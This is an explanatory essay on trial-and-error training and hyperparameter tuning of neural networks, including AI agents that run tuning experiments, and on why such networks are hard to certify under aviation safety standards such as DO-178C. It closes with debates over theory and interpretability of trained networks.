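# Trial and Error in Training Neural Networks, and Verification for High-Stakes Use

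## How networks are trained and what safety approval requires

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks can recognise images, write text and drive cars. Getting one approved for a task where a mistake could kill people is hard, because the approval procedures in aviation, road transport and medicine were developed for designs that engineers derive from written requirements.

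When a pilot switches on "roll hold", the autopilot keeps the aircraft at its current sideways lean. If the lean exceeds 30 degrees, the autopilot must instead aim for 30 degrees on the same side. This rule comes from a set of industrial benchmark problems that Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) analysed with NASA software in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*. A programmer can write it in two lines of code, and an inspector can compare the code with the written rule, check that both use 30 degrees, and test the program at 29 and 31 degrees on each side.

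Now suppose a developer trains a network to do the same job from recordings of skilled pilots. The inspector has no line of code to look for, and probably won't find the number 30 either. The network's behavior at 31 degrees depends on all its weights together. A small network may have thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network is a stack of layers in which the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a calculation that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes each sum through a fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

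Bollig gives two tiny networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three intermediate values and one output. Thirteen numbers determine what each network does. In one, the numbers are all 1, −1 or 0, and a reader with some algebra can work out that the network always returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it comes close to the larger input only in some cases. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but for −3 and −5 it returns 2.07, when the larger input is −3. The first three results give no sign of this error, and few people would spot it by looking at the weights.

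Training finds a network's weights by using a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Say a network has a single weight *w* and must predict the fuel that a flight burns, in tonnes, by multiplying *w* by the hours flown. The only example is a two-hour flight that burned 6 tonnes. If *w* starts at 1, the network predicts 2 tonnes, and the squared error, a common loss, is (2 − 6)² = 16.

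Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. It computes the slope, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls as the weight changes, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a larger *w* would lower the loss. The size of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, *w* increases by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. More steps bring *w* close to 3, the correct value. At a rate of 0.3, *w* jumps to 5.8, the loss climbs to about 31, and every further step raises it further. Real training does the same for all the weights at once, over many examples and many steps.

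The learning rate and the number of layers are hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by the developer before or around training rather than learned from the data. With one weight and one example, a line of algebra shows that any learning rate below 0.25 will work. For networks of useful size, developers mostly find good settings by trying several and comparing the results, which is called tuning.

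To compare networks fairly, a developer divides the labelled data into three sets. With 10,000 photographs, the developer might use 8,000 for training, and only these affect the weights directly. Another 1,000, the validation set, are for comparing candidates. The developer trains twenty networks with different hyperparameters, scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. Its validation score is probably a little too high, since the best of twenty often owes something to luck. The developer therefore leaves the last 1,000 photographs, the held-out test set, unused until the choice is final. The score on them estimates how well the network will do on new photographs of the same kind. Nobody derives a weight from a requirement in this procedure; the developer decides what counts as a good score and keeps a network that achieves it.

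### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Safety engineers start from a specification, a precise statement of what a component must and must not do. Verification shows that the product meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification and the product suit the real need. This sense of "validation" is unrelated to the validation set.

The autopilot rule shows how a network can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose an engineer writes the rule as a formula, counting a lean to the right as positive and a lean to the left as negative: if the angle is greater than 30, aim for 30; otherwise keep the present angle. A developer trains a small network to reproduce the formula, checks it at every tenth of a degree, and finds it always within half a degree of the formula's result. On that evidence, the network meets its specification. But −50 is not greater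 than 30, so if a pilot engages the autopilot in a 50-degree lean to the left, it will hold roughly 50 degrees instead of reducing the lean to 30. Further checks against the formula won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the formula. Validation might have caught it, either by having a pilot review the formula with left turns in mind or by testing the network in a simulator.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out that a program can meet its requirements perfectly and still fail to do its intended job. If the requirements are bad, a careful process may just implement them correctly.

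Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe, together with the planned work and evidence behind that confidence. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for large aircraft, defines "development assurance" as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. These actions include verification and validation. Certification is the authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable rules. A manufacturer with plenty of assurance can still be without a certificate if the authority does not accept the evidence.

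### How conventional critical software gets approved

The process starts with the aircraft, well before anyone looks at code. Engineers list the failure conditions, such as the loss of all pitch control or a false altitude on both pilots' displays, and grade each by its worst credible effect. The grade determines how rare the condition must be and the design assurance level (DAL) of the software involved, which is the rigour its developers must show. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) outlines the scale of levels.

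| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew may be unable to cope | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
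| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure has a fairly rough origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. Systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the British assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

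10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the intent of the British guidance in 1982. The target applies to each failure condition separately, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In words, the FAA's standard is that the condition is not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The FAA treats the calculation as only one piece of evidence alongside engineering judgement, and it separately requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe.

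Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out, but a coding mistake is in every copy of the software from the first day and causes harm whenever certain inputs trigger it. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures, and it does not ask developers to fly level A software for a billion hours. It accepts that testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible, because nobody can list all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. For such systems it accepts development assurance as the way to limit errors, with more rigour where the possible effects are worse.

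For software, that mostly means DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE developed together and RTCA issued in 2011. It describes objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence that they have been met. The standard is voluntary. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable route among possible others, but an applicant who takes this route must satisfy every objective for the relevant level.

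Safety approval for aircraft software centers on a chain of documents. The software team receives system requirements from the aircraft's systems engineers and uses them to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. At the stricter levels, the team also writes low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. It then writes the source code. At each step, reviewers check that the lower item complies with the one above it and record the link between them. Testers write tests from the requirements and run them on the executable program. An inspector can then trace a requirement about roll angle to a line of code and a test result, or trace the code back to the requirement it serves.

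The second direction matters as much as the first, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended. One way to find such code is to check coverage, which means running the tests and then looking for code that none of them exercised. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

The demands grow with the level, and Holloway and Graydon set them out one level at a time:

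- At level D, the team must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that the program satisfies them.
- Level C brings in the low-level requirements, checks on the source code, and tests that exercise every statement.
- At level B, many of the checks need independence, which means that someone other than the developer does them. Tests must also exercise both outcomes of each decision in the code.
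- Level A adds further independence and further checks on the testing. By Holloway and Graydon's reading, everything that separates it from level B concerns confidence that the software is correct, and none of it adds a new kind of claim about the product.

Meeting the objectives of DO-178C does not prove that software is safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the reasoning behind the standard as an explicit argument, and in many places they found no stated reason why meeting the objectives should be enough. The committee behind the standard had agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but there was little agreement on why. Holloway and Graydon still judged the overall argument generally adequate in the abstract, provided that a separate safety process supplies good requirements and assigns the right software level. The standard against which networks are judged therefore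 rests partly on expert consensus, but that consensus is about software whose parts a person can read and trace to a purpose.

### The argument against approval for the most critical functions

Does a trained network fit into this scheme? One line of reasoning says that for the most critical functions it does not:

1. Developers select a network by its measured scores and do not derive it from requirements.
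2. Nobody can reliably tell from its weights what it will do outside the tests.
3. Tests alone cannot show the failure rates that the most critical functions demand.
4. No other evidence yet fills the gap.

Therefore, authorities cannot approve such a network for those functions.

The aviation industry already recognises that learned models are hard to trace to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE about a draft standard for machine learning, contrasts conventional source code, which engineers can trace to functional requirements, with a learned model whose design people cannot directly understand or trace to functional needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), warns that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by handing requirements down from level to level. The standards bodies and EASA are working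 on new rules, and the draft standard of August 2025 went no higher than DAL C.

The conclusion concerns what anyone can show about a network's safety. A network could be safer than the code it replaces and still be denied approval for lack of evidence. The conclusion also applies only to the most critical functions. A network that reads runway signs to help an attentive crew might be assigned level C or D, where the requirements are less strict.

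The claim about tests also holds for hand-written software, as the FAA's reasoning on exhaustive testing suggests. Regulators approve conventional level A software because requirements, readable code and recorded checks make up for what tests cannot show. Much of the argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, and on whether something else can make up for the limits of testing a network.

There are four main ways to support the case for approval. The most obvious is test results, from both simulation and service, though the question is how far they can be extrapolated. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, but someone first has to state the property. Process records document where the data came from, how the developers trained and chose the network, and what they did when it changed. Protective architecture surrounds the network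 with monitors and fallbacks to keep a wrong output from causing a catastrophe, so the network itself can be assigned a lower assurance level. A defender of approval needs one of these, or some combination, to be strong enough for the function. Alternatively, the defender can challenge the earlier premises by specifying the intended behaviour precisely enough to verify a network against it, or by learning to interpret the weights.

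## Why training settings are found by trial and error

Before training starts, a developer has to choose the network's architecture, meaning the kinds, number and width of its layers. The developer also chooses an optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, and a schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate during training. Other choices include the data mixture, such as how much computer code to include alongside ordinary prose, and when to stop training. Developers settle most of these choices by tuning.

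Training even a small language model involves many choices. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI at Tesla, described a system called autoresearch that improves the training of a language model with about 50 million weights. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, extracted fourteen hyperparameters from its training program. Four are learning rates for different parts of the model. Others set the number of layers (they allowed 4 to 24), the amount of text per training step, and the final share of the run during which the learning rate falls (10% to 80%). One training run takes five minutes on one graphics processor, or GPU. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it was not trained on, so lower is better.

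### A tuning campaign in numbers

A developer tuning this model would probably begin with values that worked for a similar one. Karpathy's own starting values score about 0.991. The developer often then runs a sweep, varying one setting and holding the rest fixed. Trying six learning rates takes half an hour, but the best of the six may no longer be best if any of the other thirteen settings changes.

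There are far too many combinations of settings to test them all. With five values for each of the fourteen settings, a full grid has 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, runs. At five minutes per run, one GPU would need about 58,000 years. Two values per setting would reduce this to 16,384 runs and 57 days, but two values are too few to search a setting such as the learning rate properly.

Random search draws a fresh value for every setting on every run. It does well when only a few settings matter. Suppose that two of the fourteen have a large effect, and that a run succeeds whenever both lie in the best fifth of their ranges. The chance of that on any one run is 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%, whatever the other twelve settings are. In 74 runs, the chance of at least one success is

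1 − 0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 95%.

The two-value grid takes 16,384 runs but covers only four combinations of the two important settings, repeating each one 4,096 times while varying the other twelve settings, which matter little. Random search would also be impractical if all fourteen settings had to lie in the best fifth of their ranges, because each run would have only a 1 in 6.1 billion chance of meeting that condition.

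Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next run. A program fits a quick-to-compute statistical model to the settings and scores so far, picks untried settings that look promising, trains a network with them, and then refits the model. Ferreira and colleagues tested each of several search methods three times, for 24 hours each time. Random search averaged a best score of 0.987, and 56% of its runs failed because they ran out of memory. TPE, a Bayesian method that estimates where in each range the good results cluster, reached 0.977, and 11% of its runs failed. Its score was about 1.4% better than the score from Karpathy's starting values, which were already good.

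None of these methods removes human judgement. Ferreira and colleagues had to set the search ranges by hand. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) point out that automatic search replaces the problem of finding good settings with that of finding good ranges to search, and that these ranges still come from expert intuition.

### Why developers measure instead of calculating

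For the one-weight network that predicted fuel use, the learning rate had to stay below 0.25. That limit is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weight changes. With the two-hour flight, the loss is (2*w* − 6)², its curvature is 8, and 2/8 = 0.25. With a three-hour flight, the curvature is 18 and the limit drops to about 0.11, so the limit depends on the data even in a network this simple.

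In a real network, the curvature also changes as the weights move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that used all the training data at every step. The curvature in the steepest direction rose until it was close to 2 divided by the learning rate, then stayed around there. So the learning rate helps determine the curvature that a developer would want to use to calculate it.

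There is a textbook formula for the best constant learning rate when the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped:

η = D / (G√K).

Here η is the learning rate, D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G is a bound on the slope, and K is the number of steps. With D = 10, G = 2 and K = 10,000, the learning rate is 0.05. But a developer can't know D before training without knowing where the best weights are.

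The loss of a neural network isn't convex. On a convex surface, the point halfway between two best points is also a best point. This fails even for a simple network that multiplies its input by a weight *a*, then by a second weight *b*, and should return the input unchanged. The network works perfectly with both weights at 1 or both at −1, but halfway between, with both at 0, it always returns zero.

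The settings also interact, so tuning them one at a time can mislead. For example, the relation between the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step) depends on the optimiser. Simon and colleagues explain that doubling both leaves plain gradient descent on nearly the same course, if the total number of examples stays the same. With optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step for each weight, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. A developer who quadruples the batch size should therefore multiply the learning rate by four with plain gradient descent, but by two with Adam.

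By contrast, a measurement on a small model takes five minutes. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to emerge, but they acknowledge that theory still plays little part in daily practice.

### Training algorithms meant to need no tuning

Several research groups have built "learning-rate-free" optimisers, which are meant to set the learning rate themselves. Some estimate the unknown distance D during training. Kasimbeg and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, tested how close these optimisers come to eliminating tuning. They used eight workloads from the AlgoPerf benchmark, each combining a network, a dataset and a competitive target score. The tasks were predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images (with two networks), recognising speech (also with two), predicting properties of molecules, and translating text.

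First they ran the learning-rate-free methods with the default values from published code. Only one method reached any target, and only on one workload. For comparison they used AdamW and NadamW, two standard versions of Adam. For each, they drew 200 random combinations of settings, trained all eight workloads with every combination, and repeated this for three training lengths, for a total of 4,800 training runs per optimiser. They then chose one combination to use on all eight workloads.

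The table gives the best results for NadamW and Prodigy before and after the same kind of search. Prodigy is one of the more promising learning-rate-free methods.

| Task and measure | Target | NadamW after search | Prodigy with defaults | Prodigy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, loss (lower is better) | 0.1236 | 0.1235 | 0.1241 | 0.1236 |
| MRI, similarity (higher) | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
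| Images, first network, errors (lower) | 22.6% | 22.6% | 31.7% | 22.3% |
| Images, second network, errors (lower) | 22.7% | 21.4% | 25.1% | 20.8% |
| Speech, first network, word errors (lower) | 8.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Speech, second network, word errors (lower) | 12.0% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 10.3% |
| Molecules, precision (higher) | 0.281 | 0.253 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Translation, BLEU score (higher) | 30.85 | 30.07 | 0.57 | 28.81 |

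The gap on MRI scans is negligible, but on translation the default settings produced a useless network. The test of the defaults was harsh because it omitted the schedules that the inventors of several methods recommend. Kasimbeg and colleagues found no single explanation for the poor results.

After the search, Prodigy reached five of the eight targets, as many as NadamW. On AlgoPerf's overall score, which rewards reaching targets quickly, AdamW got 0.498, NadamW 0.480 and Prodigy 0.477. Not having to choose a learning rate brought no measurable advantage, and the best methods still needed a schedule and a training length. Schedule-Free Adam, an optimiser that also does without a schedule, reached seven targets in a rougher comparison.

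The tuned standard optimisers in this study also used one combination of settings for all eight workloads, so the results don't show how much a developer would gain by tuning for each task separately. Kasimbeg and colleagues chose those settings on the same workloads they used for scoring, so nobody knows how well the settings would work on other workloads. For now, developers get good defaults from settings that other people found through thousands of training runs.

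### What developers can calculate

Scaling laws have replaced some of the most expensive experiments. Simon and colleagues report that, within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a predictable curve as model size, data and compute grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is now the amount of training data. E is a floor that remains however large both become. The developer finds E, A, B, α and β by fitting the curve to smaller training runs. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget the developer can use the fitted curve to choose between a larger model and more text.

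Suppose there is so much text that the last term hardly matters, and that the loss is 4.0 with 10 million weights and 3.2 with 100 million. If the floor is zero, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.8, and the forecast for 10 billion weights is 2.05. A floor of 1.6 fits the same two measurements just as well. The part of the loss above the floor then falls by a third with each tenfold increase, from 2.4 to 1.6 in the measured runs, and the forecast is 2.31. More small runs would help distinguish the two curves, but the developer would still be forecasting beyond the sizes it has measured.

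Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture, and Simon and colleagues note that they may also depend on the optimiser. A new design therefore needs new small runs. The forecast also covers only the average loss, which a disastrous error on one input in a million would barely change.

The second calculation carries the learning rate from a small model to a large one. With an ordinary set-up, the best rate falls as layers get wider, so a rate tuned on a small model is wrong for a big one. The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, splits the rate into two parts:

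η = η₀ × width^c.

Researchers derived the exponent c mathematically, by working out which exponents keep training stable and keep the network's internal features changing as the width grows towards infinity. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, c is −1. If a search on a model of width 256 finds that a learning rate of 0.008 works best, the rate for a model of width 4,096, which is sixteen times wider, is 0.008/16 = 0.0005. The developer doesn't have to run the search on the large model, where each trial might be very expensive.

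But η₀ still has to be found by search. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. Both models have to be wide enough that the best settings no longer shift with width. Kasimbeg and colleagues add that such scaling methods assume the same kind of data and the same basic architecture at both sizes, so a rate tuned on road images isn't guaranteed to work on X-rays.

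### AI agents that run the experiments

In 2026, AI agents, language models that can run programs and act on the results, took over much of this work. Karpathy let one edit the training code for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that automatic search had existed for years. Karpathy answered that older methods could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can.

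In a comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, several language models did worse than random search when they could only choose values for the fourteen settings. An agent that was free to edit the code, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.9770 against TPE's 0.9768 (lower is better). This is a tie, because repeated runs of either method differed by about ten times as much. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a conventional search program proposed settings and the language model could overrule it on 30% of the runs. The models tested were from early 2026, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

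In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) left the search to agents, which ran 1,197 trials on three training programs. No human chose a proposal or repaired a failure. Only 45 trials gave an improvement worth keeping. Another 592 ran properly without improving anything, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. The agents lowered the loss by 0.81% on the first program, raised a benchmark score by 38.7% on the second, and cut training time by 4.59% on the third.

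Ning and colleagues also tested agents that could not see the results of earlier trials. Over 200 trials on the first program, these agents achieved a gain of 0.33%, compared with 0.73% for agents that could see the results. Much of the progress therefore came from feedback, as it does for human developers.

In larger tests that followed, the company Prime Intellect gave agents the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The agents worked on a version where the aim is to use as few steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and the better one needed 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later test with 18 models and 153 autonomous attempts, some of them eight days long. The best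 agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps. The human record had fallen by then, and according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the agent closed 81.7% of the gap to that record.

The agents in *Athanor* (October 2026) handled the later stage of training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. They built the training data, changed the algorithms and tuned the hyperparameters. On average, their version of a small model matched or beat the official version.

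This work adds some understanding of the training program. One of the agents used by Ning and colleagues traced a slowdown to a particular piece of code, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined known techniques and came up with nothing as structurally new as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) notes that in several such demonstrations, including autoresearch, a program scores every attempt against a fixed objective.

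Agents have done less well where no such score exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. So for tuning, agents mainly make the search faster and wider. They also leave a fuller record than most people would, with every failed trial and the reason for attempting it. An inspector could use that record to see how the developer arrived at a network, but not to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input.

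### Selection by score and the first premise

An inspector can trace an autopilot's 30-degree limit to a written requirement, but if a network has eight layers, the reason is usually that eight scored better than six or ten. This strongly supports the claim that developers select networks by measured scores. Scaling laws and muP weaken that claim only a little, because both start from measurements and neither relates to the network's purpose.

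Requirements can enter the process through the score. The developer of the roll-hold network could add a heavy penalty to the score whenever the network targets more than 30 degrees, and keep only candidates that never do so in testing. This makes a good network more likely, but the developer has checked the requirement only on a set of examples, and the weights still come from training. That would be true even if a complete theory supplied every hyperparameter in advance, so this part of the premise doesn't depend on how much trial and error remains.

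Trial and error doesn't by itself rule out approval. Engineers also adjust conventional autopilots by experiment, for instance by changing how strongly the controls respond to an error until the aircraft handles well. But the numbers they adjust are few and belong to a known formula, so they can calculate the autopilot's response to a roll angle that nobody has tried. The developer of a neural network would need a comparable way to work out the network's behaviour from its weights.

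## What it would mean to understand a trained network

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its exact output for any input by doing the multiplications and additions. But a driving network will receive camera images that nobody has run through it, and those are the ones an inspector worries about. People who complain that nobody understands neural networks may mean that nobody can predict the outputs for such images, that nobody knows why training works so well, or that nobody knows what mechanism the trained network uses. A developer can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

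### Why training works, how the network works and what it will do

A simple model might score the risk of pneumonia by multiplying each pixel of a chest X-ray by a weight and adding up the results. With a standard loss, training this model is a convex problem, so gradient descent with a small enough learning rate will provably approach the lowest possible loss. The developer therefore knows why training works. But if most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, which prints a small letter in the corner of its images, the model may end up with large weights on those corner pixels, and the developer would not learn this from the theory of training.

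The people who wrote a chess program know every line of its code, but they can't tell which move it will choose in an unfamiliar position without running it.

It is also possible to predict a network's behavior without knowing its mechanism. Suppose a ReLU network sets a car's braking force from the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, and all the network's weights are zero or positive. A higher speed can then never produce a lower output, because raising a layer's inputs never lowers its outputs. If tests give 60% force at 50 km/h and 70% at 60 km/h, the force at any speed in between must lie between 60% and 70%. This follows from the network's structure and the two test results, so nobody needs to know what the intermediate values stand for.

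In a very small network, the mechanism can settle everything about the outputs. One way to build Bollig's network that always returns the larger of its inputs is to calculate

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The last two terms always sum to y, and the term before them adds the difference whenever x is larger. This explanation holds for every pair of numbers, but it doesn't explain how training might arrive at those weights.

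### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and said in his talk that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi worried about machine learning in health care and public debate, and wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

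Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

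Rahimi and LeCun then came closer to agreeing. According to Synced, Rahimi said the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea, but warned that there might be no simple theorems specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under each other's gravity.

LeCun's history is a good defence of using a method in research before anyone can explain it, but the steam engine is less comforting as a guide to safety. Boilers burst and killed people throughout the nineteenth century. The risk of a burst depended on the plates, the rivets and the safety valve. Thermodynamics explained how much work an engine could get out of heat, which was not the main thing engineers needed to know to prevent bursts. They learned to test a boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure well beyond its working level. If the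 boiler held, they had good reason to trust it at lower pressures, because the stress in the plates rises with the pressure.

One test could therefore replace many, as with the braking network. Someone certifying a neural network might also manage without a full theory of training, but would need something that serves the same purpose as the rule about pressure and stress.

### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

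Rahimi's charge and LeCun's reply both fit the history of batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. The method adjusts the values inside a network during training. Suppose one of these values is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch. The method subtracts the average, 5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results by learned amounts. If a change in an earlier layer doubles the four original values, the normalised values stay the same.

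Networks with batch normalisation train faster and more reliably, and developers soon used it almost everywhere. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to how layers normally interact during training, when each layer has to keep adapting as earlier layers change the values it receives. They called these changes "internal covariate shift" and said their method reduces them.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested that explanation directly. They trained one image classifier with batch normalisation and another with random noise added straight after the normalisation. The noise's average and spread changed at every step, so later layers received even less stable values than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one without noise, and much better than a network without normalisation.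 Adding the same noise to the network without normalisation stopped it from training at all.

They also tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they compared the slope of the loss before and after updating the earlier layers. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two slopes should have become more alike, but they were often less alike. In a 25-layer network without functions such as ReLU, the slopes hardly differed without batch normalisation but were almost unrelated when it was used.

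Santurkar and colleagues offered another explanation, that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the slope at one point remains a good guide further along and training can take larger steps. Their measurements supported this. The slope changed less along a step in networks with batch normalisation, by a factor of nearly a hundred, especially early in training. They also proved a smoothing effect under certain conditions. Networks with other kinds of normalisation trained about as well, even though their layers' inputs shifted more than those in a network with no normalisation.

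Rahimi could fairly say that thousands of researchers had used a method whose accepted explanation failed a fairly simple experiment. LeCun could reply that the method had worked all along, and that researchers found a better explanation within three years. For a certifier, it matters more that classifiers already trained with batch normalisation gave the same outputs after researchers changed their minds in 2018 about why the method helped. The old explanation would have been worthless as safety evidence, and the new one, though probably closer to the truth, is little help in predicting what a particular classifier will do with a strange image.

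Rahimi's complaint still applies. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that research is still split between chasing benchmark scores and proving theorems about idealised models. Researchers should instead state what measurable pattern an idea predicts, Diaz-Rodriguez argues, and then design an experiment to test for it. The noise experiment is a good example of this approach.

### Learning mechanics

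In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon and colleagues side with LeCun and add that the theory is now arriving. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They are optimistic partly because the equations of training are known and researchers can record every weight at every step. But huge numbers of weights affect one another, so they look for cases simple enough to solve, limits such as infinite width, and regularities like the scaling laws.

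The network that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b* is one of the solvable cases. Suppose the correct overall multiplier is *s*. If *a* and *b* start out equal and small, the loss is half the squared error, and the steps are tiny, the product *u* = *ab* grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where *t* is the learning rate times the number of steps. Growth is slow while *u* is close to zero, then speeds up, and levels off as *u* approaches *s*. Now train two such pairs side by side, one that has to reach 4 and one that has to reach 1, both from a starting product of 0.001. At *t* = 2 the first pair has practically reached 4, while the second is only at 0.05. The second needs until about *t* = 6 to get to 0.99.

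The network learns the stronger pattern first. Simon and colleagues describe the same order in larger networks without functions such as ReLU, given suitable data and starting weights, and report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones. If a developer stopped training early, an inspector could sensibly check whether the network had missed faint patterns in the data.

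Simon and colleagues want the theory to support AI safety, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They acknowledge that the theory mainly describes coarse statistics, and they favour accurate average-case predictions over strict worst-case bounds. Tracking individual weights in a practical system seems almost hopeless to them.

Average-case laws could help a certifier, even though certifiers have to worry about rare disasters, because the FAA's one-in-a-billion target is itself an average over flight hours. The certifier wants a law that predicts how often a network will give a dangerous output in service. But the best-established laws predict other quantities, mainly the loss, and usually for data similar to the training data.

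The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is trying to estimate the rate of dangerous outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure without having to observe one. Engineers already estimate failure rates this way for simple devices. If an alarm fails only when thirty independent switches are all off, and each is off half the time, its failure rate is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. But if the switches share a power supply, they may all go off together, and the true rate could be far higher.

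Winer's method would face the same risk if it missed some of a network's structure. It also needs a description of the inputs the network will receive. Winer presents the method as a hoped-for pipeline, so a certifier can't use it yet.

### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers look for the mechanism inside a trained network. Their most ambitious approach is reverse engineering, in which they split the network into parts, work out what each part does, and explain the network's behaviour from how the parts interact. If this succeeded completely, an inspector could perhaps review a network much as a programmer reviews source code.

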